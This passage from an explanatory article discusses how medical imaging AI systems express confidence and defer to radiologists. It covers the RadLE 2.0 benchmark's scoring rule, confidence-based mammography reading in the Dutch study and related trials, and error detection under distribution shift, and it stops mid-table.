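Datta describes the scoring rule as the confidence rating multiplied by +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An answer rated 4 therefore gains or loses 4 points. An answer rated 0 scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, and so does "I don't know".

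Over 200 cases, this rule gives at most 800 points, but the published maximum is 2,000, so the lab must have rescaled the scores. The simplest conversion makes each step on the scale worth 2.5 points and a fully confident answer worth 10. The examples below assume this conversion.

Suppose a rating puts $s$ points at stake and the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected score is

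$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1)$$

| Chance of being right | Rating 0 | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The best rating is 4 when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0 or "I don't know" when it is more likely wrong, so ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are never the best choice. This holds for any point values, as long as each rating's gain equals its loss and higher ratings put more points at stake. The rule therefore penalises honest moderate confidence and, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule.

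For example, suppose two models give the same 200 answers, half with a 90% chance of being right and half with a 60% chance. One model rates the first half 4 and the second half 2, which gives an expected score of 900 and a type 2 AUC of about 0.70. The other rates everything 4, which gives a higher expected score of 1,000 but a type 2 AUC of only 0.5.

How much this distorted the results depends partly on whether the prompt explained the scoring. If it did, a model could raise its score by using only the ends of the scale. Even without an explanation, a model's score would still depend on how extreme its ratings happened to be.

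The rule discourages confident guessing. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than no answer. In RadLE 2.0, the same guess made with full confidence loses 8 points on average. However, a guess with a confidence rating of 0 loses no points and could still raise a model's accuracy.

The rule also undervalues "I don't know". In a hospital, that answer would send the case to a radiologist, who might be right on 80% of such cases. On the same scale, the radiologist's reading would be worth 10 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 6 points, minus a deduction for the radiologist's time. If that deduction is small, the model should answer only when it is at least about 80% likely to be right, but the scoring rule rewards it for answering even when it is only 51% likely to be right.

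### Why three different models came first

The lab reports three indices. The accuracy index measures how often a model is right across all 200 cases. The confidence-weighted index, the main one, adds up the points. The handover index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers without help, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

On the confidence-weighted index, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index. According to The Decoder, its rate of made-up answers had recently fallen by nearly half because the model declined to answer more often.

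Three invented systems show how the leaders can differ. Each gives every answer a confidence of 4. The last row assumes that a radiologist reads the cases a system doesn't answer and gets 80% of them right.

| | System E | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 | 100 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 30 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 70 | 117 |
| Accuracy over all cases | 55% | 50% | 37.5% |
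| Confidence-weighted score | 200 | 700 | 670 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 55% | 77% | 90% |
| Right in total, with the radiologist | 110 | 156 | 169 |

System E answers every case and gets the most right, but the penalties for its errors cancel most of its points. System F has the highest weighted score. System G is the best to pair with a radiologist, because it answers only when it is very likely to be right. The radiologist alone would get 160 of the 200 cases right, so using F would save 130 readings but give slightly worse results than the radiologist working alone. The lab's handover index differs from the total in the last row but rewards similar behaviour.

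The real results suggest that abstaining at the right time matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but no model scored above 758, so its weighted score was at least 231 points lower than theirs. Replacing a fully confident error with "I don't know" saves 10 points, so about 23 such changes could close a 231-point gap. The radiologists' lead over Gemini is therefore probably due more to how they used the ratings and the "I don't know" option than to knowing more diagnoses.

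The lab's researchers also think several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open models and models trained specifically for medicine had the most to gain, because they answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

### What the weighted score can't distinguish

The weighted score mixes accuracy, metacognitive sensitivity and willingness to answer, so two very different systems can get the same score. Suppose System J answers all 200 cases with a confidence of 4 and gets 138 right. It would score 760, about the same as Claude Fable 5, but its type 2 AUC would be 0.5.

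System K gets only 100 cases right but uses the scale well:

| Confidence | K's right answers | K's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 46 |
| 0 | 0 | 49 |

K also scores 760, but its type 2 AUC is 0.95. A hospital that acted only on answers rated 4 would get 95 from K, 5 of them wrong. It would get 200 from J, 62 of them wrong, with no way to tell which.

The type 2 AUC can also mislead when a model abstains. If K answered "I don't know" wherever it had given a rating of 0 or 1, its score would rise to 850. Its remaining answers would all have the same confidence, so their type 2 AUC would fall to 0.5, even though K recognized its doubtful cases as well as before. A benchmark could avoid this by asking for a best guess and a confidence rating on every case, including those where the model would abstain. Otherwise, readers need the number of abstentions as well as the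 AUC.

The lab's charts divide each model's right and wrong answers by confidence level, and the calculation requires only those counts. A large number of confident errors does not show that a model's confidence is uninformative, although The Decoder draws that conclusion from the charts. For example, a model might rate 95 of its 100 right answers and 60 of its 100 wrong ones at 4, and the rest at 2. It would make many confident errors and have a type 2 AUC of only 0.675. Yet 40 of the 45 answers rated 2 would be wrong, so a doctor would have good reason to recheck them.

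The Decoder's claim that the models "still lack any sense of their own limits" may be too strong for the best of them. A model that answered every case, with confidence unrelated to whether it was right, would need at least 69% accuracy to match Claude Fable 5's score of 758. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 51% to 57% of the first version's cases. If the new cases are about as hard, Claude, which was less accurate than Gemini, could have reached 758 only by abstaining or lowering its confidence on many of the cases it didn't get right.

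### Points that reward moderate confidence

A benchmark can keep the 0-to-4 scale and still reward honest ratings if the losses rise faster than the gains. The following values would do this:

| Confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | below 20% |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | 20–40% |
| 2 | +7 | −3 | 40–60% |
| 3 | +9 | −6 | 60–80% |
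| 4 | +10 | −10 | above 80% |

Moving up one rating is worthwhile if the extra gain times the chance of being right exceeds the extra loss times the chance of being wrong. Going from 3 to 4 adds 1 point to the gain and 4 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The maximum over 200 cases is still 2,000.

Researchers already use rules of this kind to train radiology models. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that teaches report-writing models to state their confidence. It uses the logarithmic scoring rule. If a model states a confidence of $c$, the reward is $\log c$ when it is right and $\log(1-c)$ when it is wrong. The expected reward is

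$$p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c)$$

which is highest when $c = p$. A false claim of near-certainty is extremely costly, because $\log(1-c)$ falls without limit as $c$ approaches 1. ConRad substantially improved calibration, and its scores for whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgement. A radiologist could use the scores to find the statements that most need checking.

Even with a proper scoring rule, RadLE's weighted score would depend on accuracy, so the lab would need to report the type 2 AUC separately.

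### Hard cases and ordinary work

RadLE's scores do not estimate how often a model would be wrong in daily practice. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose complex cases that radiologists struggle with for the first version, which they describe as "spectrum biased". The Radiological Society of North America's *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026) makes the general point that rare and difficult cases can reveal a model's weaknesses, but a large set of routine cases may give a better estimate of its clinical performance.

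The choice of cases also affects what a confidence rating means. Suppose a model's fully confident answers are right 60% of the time on hard cases and 98% of the time on easy ones. If 90% of those answers are on easy cases, about 94% of them are right. A hospital that judged the ratings by the hard cases alone would trust them too little.

Hard cases still matter because they may be the ones people bring to an AI. Brian McDonough, the physician who interviewed Datta for ReachMD, said he would probably turn to AI on the toughest cases, when he was confused. Patients may do the same. Datta says the benchmark's first version simulated a patient giving a chatbot a single image and asking for the diagnosis. A hospital radiologist would normally also have other information, such as earlier scans and the patient's history.

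The human score also depends on who reads the images and how hard the images are to read. In the study that Gueta reported, clinicians read only 37% of the hardest bone X-rays correctly. Under RadLE's rule, answers with that accuracy would lose an average of 2.6 points each if they were given with full confidence. The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 gained an average of 4.9 points per case.

With only 200 cases, chance has a large effect on the scores. System F's score of 700 has a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 900, because another set of 200 similar cases could give a different result. Comparisons between models are usually more precise because the models all read the same cases, but a lead of a few dozen points could easily be luck. A model's score can also change when the test is repeated. Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 in three runs on the first version's 50 cases.

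Datta told ReachMD that even 99.9% accuracy would not be enough for an AI to diagnose patients without a human check. RadLE 2.0 is far too small to test that standard. A model that answered all 200 cases without error could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1.5%. If a model handed over half the cases, there would be even less evidence about the accuracy of its own answers.

The lab plans to add new models as they appear and has announced a full paper analysing costs and types of error, which it had not yet published when it launched RadLE 2.0. Datta warns that leaderboard results almost never hold up in practice, and advises hospitals to try a system on site before signing a large contract.

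## Mammography screening in which AI reads only when confident

A doctor who sees an AI system's confidence score has to decide how much weight to give it. Deferral replaces that judgment with a fixed rule. If the system's confidence is high enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise, radiologists read the scan as usual.

Breast screening is an obvious place to try AI that reads only when confident, because radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of screening mammograms are free of cancer. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

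### From score to decision

A deferral system handles each examination in five steps:

1. The AI gives the examination a score for how likely it is to show cancer.
2. It also gives a measure of its confidence in that score.
3. A program compares the confidence with a threshold that researchers chose in advance, using past examinations with known outcomes.
4. If the confidence is below the threshold, radiologists read the examination, whatever its cancer score.
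5. If the confidence is above the threshold, the cancer score alone decides. The programme recalls the woman for more tests if the score is above a second threshold, and otherwise clears her.

*MAMMO* (2018) describes an early deferral system that learned to keep the patients it could diagnose confidently. They were generally at lower risk, such as younger women and those with less dense breasts. Other designs let the AI clear women but not recall them. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that designs clearing low-risk examinations removed 20% to 70% of them from radiologists' work.

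Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a system that assesses mammograms on its own when it is highly certain and refers the rest to a radiologist. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, also accounts for the clinician's ability. It uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which the clinician was more reliable than the AI, and defers to the clinician at those scores.

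### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the confidence threshold lets the AI keep more cases, but usually at the price of more errors. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of cases the AI keeps, and risk is its error rate among them. Let $\theta$ be the AI's accuracy over all cases, $H$ the share of its correct answers above the threshold, and $F$ the share of its errors above the threshold. Then

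$$\text{coverage} = \theta H + (1-\theta)F \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{(1-\theta)F}{\theta H + (1-\theta)F}$$

$H$ and $F$ are also the two axes of the curve behind the type 2 AUC, so they reflect metacognitive sensitivity, while $\theta$ is accuracy. Risk depends on both. Suppose three systems each read 100 scans:

| | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 95% |
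| Type 2 AUC | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Risk when it keeps all 100 scans | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Risk when it keeps 80 | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| Risk when it keeps 50 | 20% | 4% | 5% |

System Q makes 20 errors on 100 scans, but only 2 are among its 50 most confident answers and 7 among its top 80. P and R are no less confident when they are wrong than when they are right, so deferring their least confident cases doesn't lower their error rate on the rest. A hospital that wants the AI to read half the scans should choose Q, and one that wants it to read 80% should choose R, even though Q has the higher type 2 AUC.

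### The Dutch study

In August 2025, the journal *Radiology* published "AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident", by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the study used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening. Another 34 were interval cancers, meaning they were found between screening rounds.

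The AI looks for suspicious regions, scores each one, and combines the results into a probability of malignancy from 1 to 100. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight measures of the AI's uncertainty. Some come directly from the score, while others use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. Using data from half of the women, the researchers looked for the thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without lowering cancer detection or raising recalls. They then tested those thresholds on the other half.

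Three of the eight measures made such a split possible. The best was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region.

| Strategy | Read by radiologists | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI decides when certain, radiologists read the rest | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI clears the lowest scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | similar | similar |
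| AI decides everything | 0% | similar | 52.8 |

Used alone, the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists but recalled more than twice as many women. At this setting, deferral therefore mainly prevented false alarms, though it also caught some cancers. RSNA shows two cancers, with scores of 40 and 44, that the AI would have dismissed if it had not been uncertain enough to defer to the radiologists.

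The difference between 61.9% and 91.1% comes partly from the confidence measure and partly from the decisions the AI was allowed to make. In the strategy that needed 91.1%, the AI could only clear women, not recall them. It could therefore miss cancers that radiologists would have found, but could not offset those misses by recalling women whose cancers the radiologists had missed.

The AI's diagnostic AUC was 0.96 on examinations where it was certain and 0.87 where it was uncertain. This is good evidence that its verdicts were more reliable when it was certain, but neither figure is a type 2 AUC. Some of the difference is also expected because the method puts the extreme scores in one group and the middling ones in the other.

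### One limit for two kinds of verdict

Verboom told RSNA that the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Yet her team's best measure is a simple function of just such a score. For a region with an average score of $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when $p$ is 50% and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0% or 100%. A limit on entropy is therefore the same as two cut-offs on the region's score, one near the bottom of the scale and the other equally far from the top.

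Under the strategy based on this measure, the AI would have missed one cancer that radiologists found at screening. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The case was hard for people too, since one radiologist saw something suspicious and another didn't. The AI gave the examination a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which was low enough to count as certain. By the formula, that entropy corresponds to a region score of about 13%.

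If that score were a true probability, the woman's 13% chance of cancer would be about 20 times the screening average, and few doctors would call it a confident negative. But 13% and 87% have the same entropy, so a rule with a single entropy limit treats them as equally confident. The score may not be well calibrated, and her real risk could have been much lower. Even so, a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, so it would be safer to set a stricter limit for clearing women than for recalling them.

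*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how radiologists would perform if AI used separate cut-offs to clear the lowest-scoring examinations, recall the highest-scoring ones, or do both. On mammography data, using both cut-offs could improve on radiologists alone, even where the AI was no better than they were.

The Dutch team also proposes, in a passage quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, that the AI alone should handle only low scores with high certainty. The AI made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so having radiologists check them would raise the radiologists' share of the reading only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. It might lower detection slightly if they overruled correct recalls. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, but this change would add a radiologist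 only for women the AI would otherwise have recalled on its own.

### Why a pooled type 2 AUC can hide missed cancers

With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a system that calls everyone healthy is right 99.4% of the time. The same imbalance distorts the type 2 AUC. Suppose an AI reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and reports either high or low confidence:

| The AI's verdict | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
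|---|---|---|---|
| "No cancer", right | 9,063 | 477 | 9,540 |
| "No cancer", wrong (missed cancer) | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| "Cancer", right | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| "Cancer", wrong (false alarm) | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The AI's confidence is high for 95% of its correct answers but only 8% of its errors, so its type 2 AUC is 0.93. But its confidence is also high for 14 of the 15 cancers it misses, almost the same share as for the healthy women it correctly clears.

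The pooled figure is an average over all pairs of a correct answer and an error. Let $C_i$ be the number of correct answers with verdict $i$, $E_j$ the number of errors with verdict $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the type 2 AUC calculated from these two groups alone. With $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors in total,

$$\text{type 2 AUC} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{C_iE_j}{C\,E}\,A_{ij}$$

| Correct answer | Error | Share of pairs | AUC for these pairs |
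|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman cleared | False alarm | 95.9% | 0.95 |
| Healthy woman cleared | Missed cancer | 3.6% | 0.51 |
| Cancer found | False alarm | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| Cancer found | Missed cancer | 0.02% | 0.43 |

Almost all the pairs compare an easy negative with a false alarm. A radiologist would never need to make that comparison, because the AI's verdicts on the two cases already differ. A radiologist does need to know which of the AI's positive verdicts are false alarms and which of its negative verdicts are missed cancers. The AI's confidence is a good guide to the false alarms (AUC 0.88) but almost useless for identifying the missed cancers (AUC 0.51).

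The risk-coverage curve can also hide missed cancers. If this AI kept only its high-confidence verdicts, it would read 91% of the examinations and its error rate would fall from 4.2% to 0.4%, but it would still miss 14 of the 60 cancers. A programme therefore needs a separate type 2 AUC and risk-coverage curve for each kind of verdict.

### How to check the confident negatives

Estimating the type 2 AUC separately for negative verdicts takes a great deal of data. In the example, 10,000 women yield only 15 missed cancers. If that AUC were 0.75, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. The programme would also have to wait for the interval cancers to appear.

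A more direct check is to count the cancers among the women the AI clears. From this count, *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the cancer rate with the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit is the highest rate at which at least 1% of samples would, by chance, contain as few cancers as were observed. The calculation uses one score per examination, because several images of the same woman are not independent evidence.

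They also try to improve the separation. During training, a program repeatedly recalculates the threshold below which the AI would dismiss an examination, and penalizes the model when images with cancer come close to it. On 5,997 Canadian examinations, the AI could then dismiss 19.7% while leaving at least 98% of the cancers for radiologists. A model with ordinary training couldn't reach the 98% target. On a second dataset, the new training raised the share dismissed from 7.0% to 14.3%.

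The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A dismissal rate of 19.7% means about 1,180 cleared examinations. If two of the 149 cancers were among them, which the 98% target allows, the upper limit on the cancer rate among cleared women would be about 7 per 1,000. With none, it would be about 4 per 1,000. The Canadian data contained 25 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about four times the usual rate, so the limit for ordinary screening would have to be calculated separately. A programme would need about 4,600 cleared examinations without a cancer to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 per 1,000.

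The Dutch result is stronger on this point but still uncertain. Based on the reported percentages, the AI cleared roughly 7,800 examinations in the test half. One of them was a cancer, a rate of about 0.13 per 1,000, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 0.7 per 1,000. That count excludes interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed and the AI could also have cleared with confidence.

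### Three zones for the radiologist

At the RSNA conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented a framework that aims to reduce automation bias by sorting the AI's verdicts into three zones. Positive verdicts are reliable in the rule-in zone, as are negative verdicts in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, they advise radiologists to rely on their own judgement. This is advice rather than deferral, because radiologists still read every mammogram.

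Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the framework | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the framework's sensitivity as 93%, not 95%. Negative predictive value, the share of negative verdicts that are right, depends heavily on how many of the women have cancer. If readers correctly cleared 70% to 90% of the healthy women, the figures for radiologists working without AI imply that about half of the cases had cancer. In ordinary screening, clearing every woman without reading her mammogram would give a negative predictive value of 99.4%, so the 94.6% can't be used to judge how safe the framework would be there.

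Hall gives no number of cases or readers. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 detections out of 60, so the test may have been very small, and Bahl says larger reader studies are needed. Specificity did not differ statistically significantly, but a small study could easily miss a real rise in false alarms.

The figures also don't include how many cases fell into each zone or how often the AI was right in each. If most cases were in the uncertain zone, the framework would save radiologists little effort. Without results for the rule-out zone, nobody can tell whether the AI's confident negatives were safe, even if overall sensitivity rose.

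### From past scans to a working clinic

The Dutch results come from a simulation that assumes radiologists would read the referred examinations just as they did when they read everything. The cancer rate among those examinations would hardly change, because the AI handles obvious cancers as well as obvious normals (there were 8.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations where it was uncertain and 9.8 where it was certain). But radiologists would no longer have easy cases between the hard ones, which might tire them or change how readily they recall women. If the AI only cleared women, the cancer rate in the remaining examinations would rise by about 60%, which could also change how radiologists read them.

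Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. The cases referred to radiologists are therefore ones they read less accurately than usual, though they may still read them better than the AI.

The saving in time would probably be smaller than 38%. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds. If the examinations that the AI reads would each take a radiologist 30 seconds and the others 60, the saving would be about 24%. The study also found that halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since they have many other tasks. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that her figures would differ in countries such as the United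 States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

Thresholds can also go out of date. The Dutch team set and tested theirs on women from the same screening unit, with one manufacturer's machines. New software or another hospital's scanner could shift the scores. If an AI clears every examination scoring below 10 and an update lowers all scores by 3 points, examinations that used to score between 10 and 13 would go unread. At first, the hospital would notice only a drop in its radiologists' workload. A sudden change in the share of examinations that the AI handles alone is therefore worth investigating at once. Rereading a sample of cleared examinations is a weaker safeguard. If 1 in 1,000 of them contained a cancer, a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none.

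Prospective studies, which follow women as they are screened, have mostly tested AI alongside radiologists. The randomized MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest evidence that AI scores can safely guide who reads which mammograms. Shafie and colleagues report that it cut screen-reading workload by 44% while maintaining cancer detection, and that the interval cancer rate was no worse than with standard double reading. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI's score mainly decided whether a second radiologist read it too.

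AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. The study compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists and also explored AI reading alone, but radiologists read the same examinations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on an AI in Germany that tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists read those too, so the results for leaving them unread by radiologists are modeled estimates.

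Larger reductions in human reading have so far come from analyses of past scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

According to Allegretto, Verboom's team plans a prospective study of its strategy. The study would have to be large because, at the rate in the Dutch data, the AI would clear about 38,000 of every 100,000 examinations, and only about five of those would contain a cancer that radiologists would have found.

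## Image classifiers given unfamiliar or missing scans

A hospital that buys an AI system usually has only the developer's test results, which come from other hospitals' scans. The buyer's scanners and patients may differ from those in the tests. This difference, called distribution shift, can change both the system's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call an error made with high confidence a silent failure, because the doctor gets no warning to check it.

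Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, made the first broad comparison of confidence scores on medical images under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on four kinds of image and tested them under three kinds of shift: altered images, for example with added blur or changed brightness; images from sources kept out of the training data, such as a particular clinic; and variants of disease kept out of the training data, such as lung nodules with spiky edges.

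They compared nine confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, an analyst starts with the most confident answer, adds the others in order of confidence, and averages the error rate over all the steps. Lower is better. These are the results when confidence was the highest class probability:

| Images | Like the training data | Altered | New source | New disease variants |
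|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

The skin classifier labeled lesions as benign or malignant. On types of lesion missing from its training data, it performed at about chance level, and none of the nine scores brought the AURC below 45%. Bungert and colleagues conclude that no score reliably prevents silent failures.

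One scoring method did best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but fell behind on images from a Barcelona hospital. Some malignant lesions from New York were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, so they looked like typical benign ones and had no obvious feature that would lower the classifier's confidence.

These figures don't show how much metacognitive sensitivity fell, because AURC also depends on accuracy. If a system's error rate is $e$ and its confidence is uninformative, its AURC is $e$. If its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, its AURC is

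$$\text{AURC}^* = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

AURC can therefore range from 2.1% with perfect ranking to 20% with uninformative ranking when the error rate is 20%, and from 9.4% to 40% when the error rate is 40%. The rise in AURC on chest X-rays from 15.3% to 23.1% could come entirely from extra errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) subtracts the minimum AURC to isolate ranking quality, but this only partly removes the effect of the error rate. With uninformative ranking, the remainder is 17.9% at the lower error rate and 30.6% at the higher one.

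### Judging a score by the errors it catches

Researchers in several fields have proposed ways to make classifiers safer, and each field has used its own tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that every method meant to catch a classifier's errors should be judged by whether it catches them.

Jaeger and colleagues mainly criticize out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. The usual test checks whether a confidence score picks out unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right. In their example of a classifier that tells apes from bears, the test rewards low confidence when the classifier correctly labels an unfamiliar breed of ape, and high confidence when it mistakes a familiar bear for an ape. In a hospital, such a detector could send every scan from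 a new machine to a radiologist while letting through the classifier's errors on scans from the old one.

They treat calibration as a separate task and prefer AURC to type 2 AUC because some methods change the classifier's answers as well as its confidence. A method that added easily spotted errors would raise the type 2 AUC while making the system worse. On two standard sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a higher type 2 AUC than random dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave a better (lower) AURC.

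That is a good reason to use AURC when choosing between complete systems. A doctor who already has a system still needs the type 2 AUC to know how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Which methods improve the ranking

In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on photographs and pathology slides, no published alternative outperformed the highest class probability across a realistic range of shifts.

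Some alternatives only rescale this probability. With two labels, for example, entropy ranks cases in exactly the same order, so Bungert and colleagues got identical results with both scores on skin lesions and lung nodules. Recalibration also leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error on an outside set of images from 21.1% to 11.6% but barely changed the diagnostic AUC.

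Rounding can damage the ranking of answers by confidence. If a computer stores a network's outputs with too few digits, many near-certain probabilities become exactly 1, so right and wrong answers tie. On pathology slides, one network's type 2 AUC was 0.96 at the usual precision and 0.89 at half that precision. A hospital could easily avoid this loss.

Running the network repeatedly with random dropout can improve the ranking, but not reliably. It gave the best overall results in Bungert and colleagues' comparison, though the gains were small. On chest X-rays from a new source, it lowered the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%. It improved results on brightened chest X-rays but worsened them on darkened ones.

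Jaeger and colleagues found a more serious reversal on pathology slides. On familiar slides, both the highest probability and dropout gave one network an AURC below 0.01%. On unfamiliar slides, the AURC was 6.3% with the highest probability and 30.4% with dropout. A hospital that chose dropout because of its results on familiar slides would have made the system much less safe on unfamiliar ones.

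Ensembles do about as well as dropout. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, compared ensembles, dropout and a combination of the two on MRI scans of brain tumours. They trained on 1,466 cases and tested on 236 from two separate collections. Uncertainty estimates helped detect errors in every task, but no method was consistently best.

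Another score measures an image's distance from the training data. The network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the score is how far this list lies from those of the training images. Distance is most useful when an image is completely out of place. When Jaeger and colleagues showed pictures of animals and vehicles to a network trained on house numbers, distance did slightly better than the highest probability (AURC of 4.9% against 5.3%, where lower is better). On the unfamiliar pathology slides, it did worse (9.5% against 6.3%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that slight differences in how images are taken can reduce accuracy without triggering a distance alarm. Distance could therefore catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest system, but it's a poor replacement for confidence on ordinary chest X-rays.

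### One chest X-ray system at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether type 2 AUC carries over to other hospitals, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks scored each X-ray for twelve findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold set on NIH data. Confidence was the score's distance from that threshold. The table gives one network's results on the findings it flagged.

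| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that were right | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| Type 2 AUC for flags | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The type 2 AUC was modest everywhere and changed little. The Stanford figure is based on only 480 flags, so its 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.66 and the apparent fall could be due to chance. The rise in Hanoi may partly reflect better labels. Panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images, whereas a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Unreliable labels mark some right answers as wrong and some wrong answers as right, which usually pulls the measured type 2 AUC towards 0.5.

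The thresholds carried over much less well. The network found 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although its diagnostic AUC there was still about 0.83. It generally gave patients with oedema higher scores than patients without it, but almost none of the oedema patients' scores reached the old threshold. A hospital could correct this by setting a new threshold using its own cases.

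Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest and added this to the confidence score. At NIH, answers with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. The check fitted at NIH therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi, raising the AURC from 41.5% to 42.7%. Confidence alone was more useful, as keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi flags reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

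### A trained score that lost its advantage

Metacognitive sensitivity can fall much further when it comes from special training. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma, a small medical model that reads images and text, to state its confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions about medical images. They trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on that collection and two others.

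| Test | Accuracy after training | Calibration error after training | Type 2 AUC before training | Type 2 AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same collection) | 81% | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
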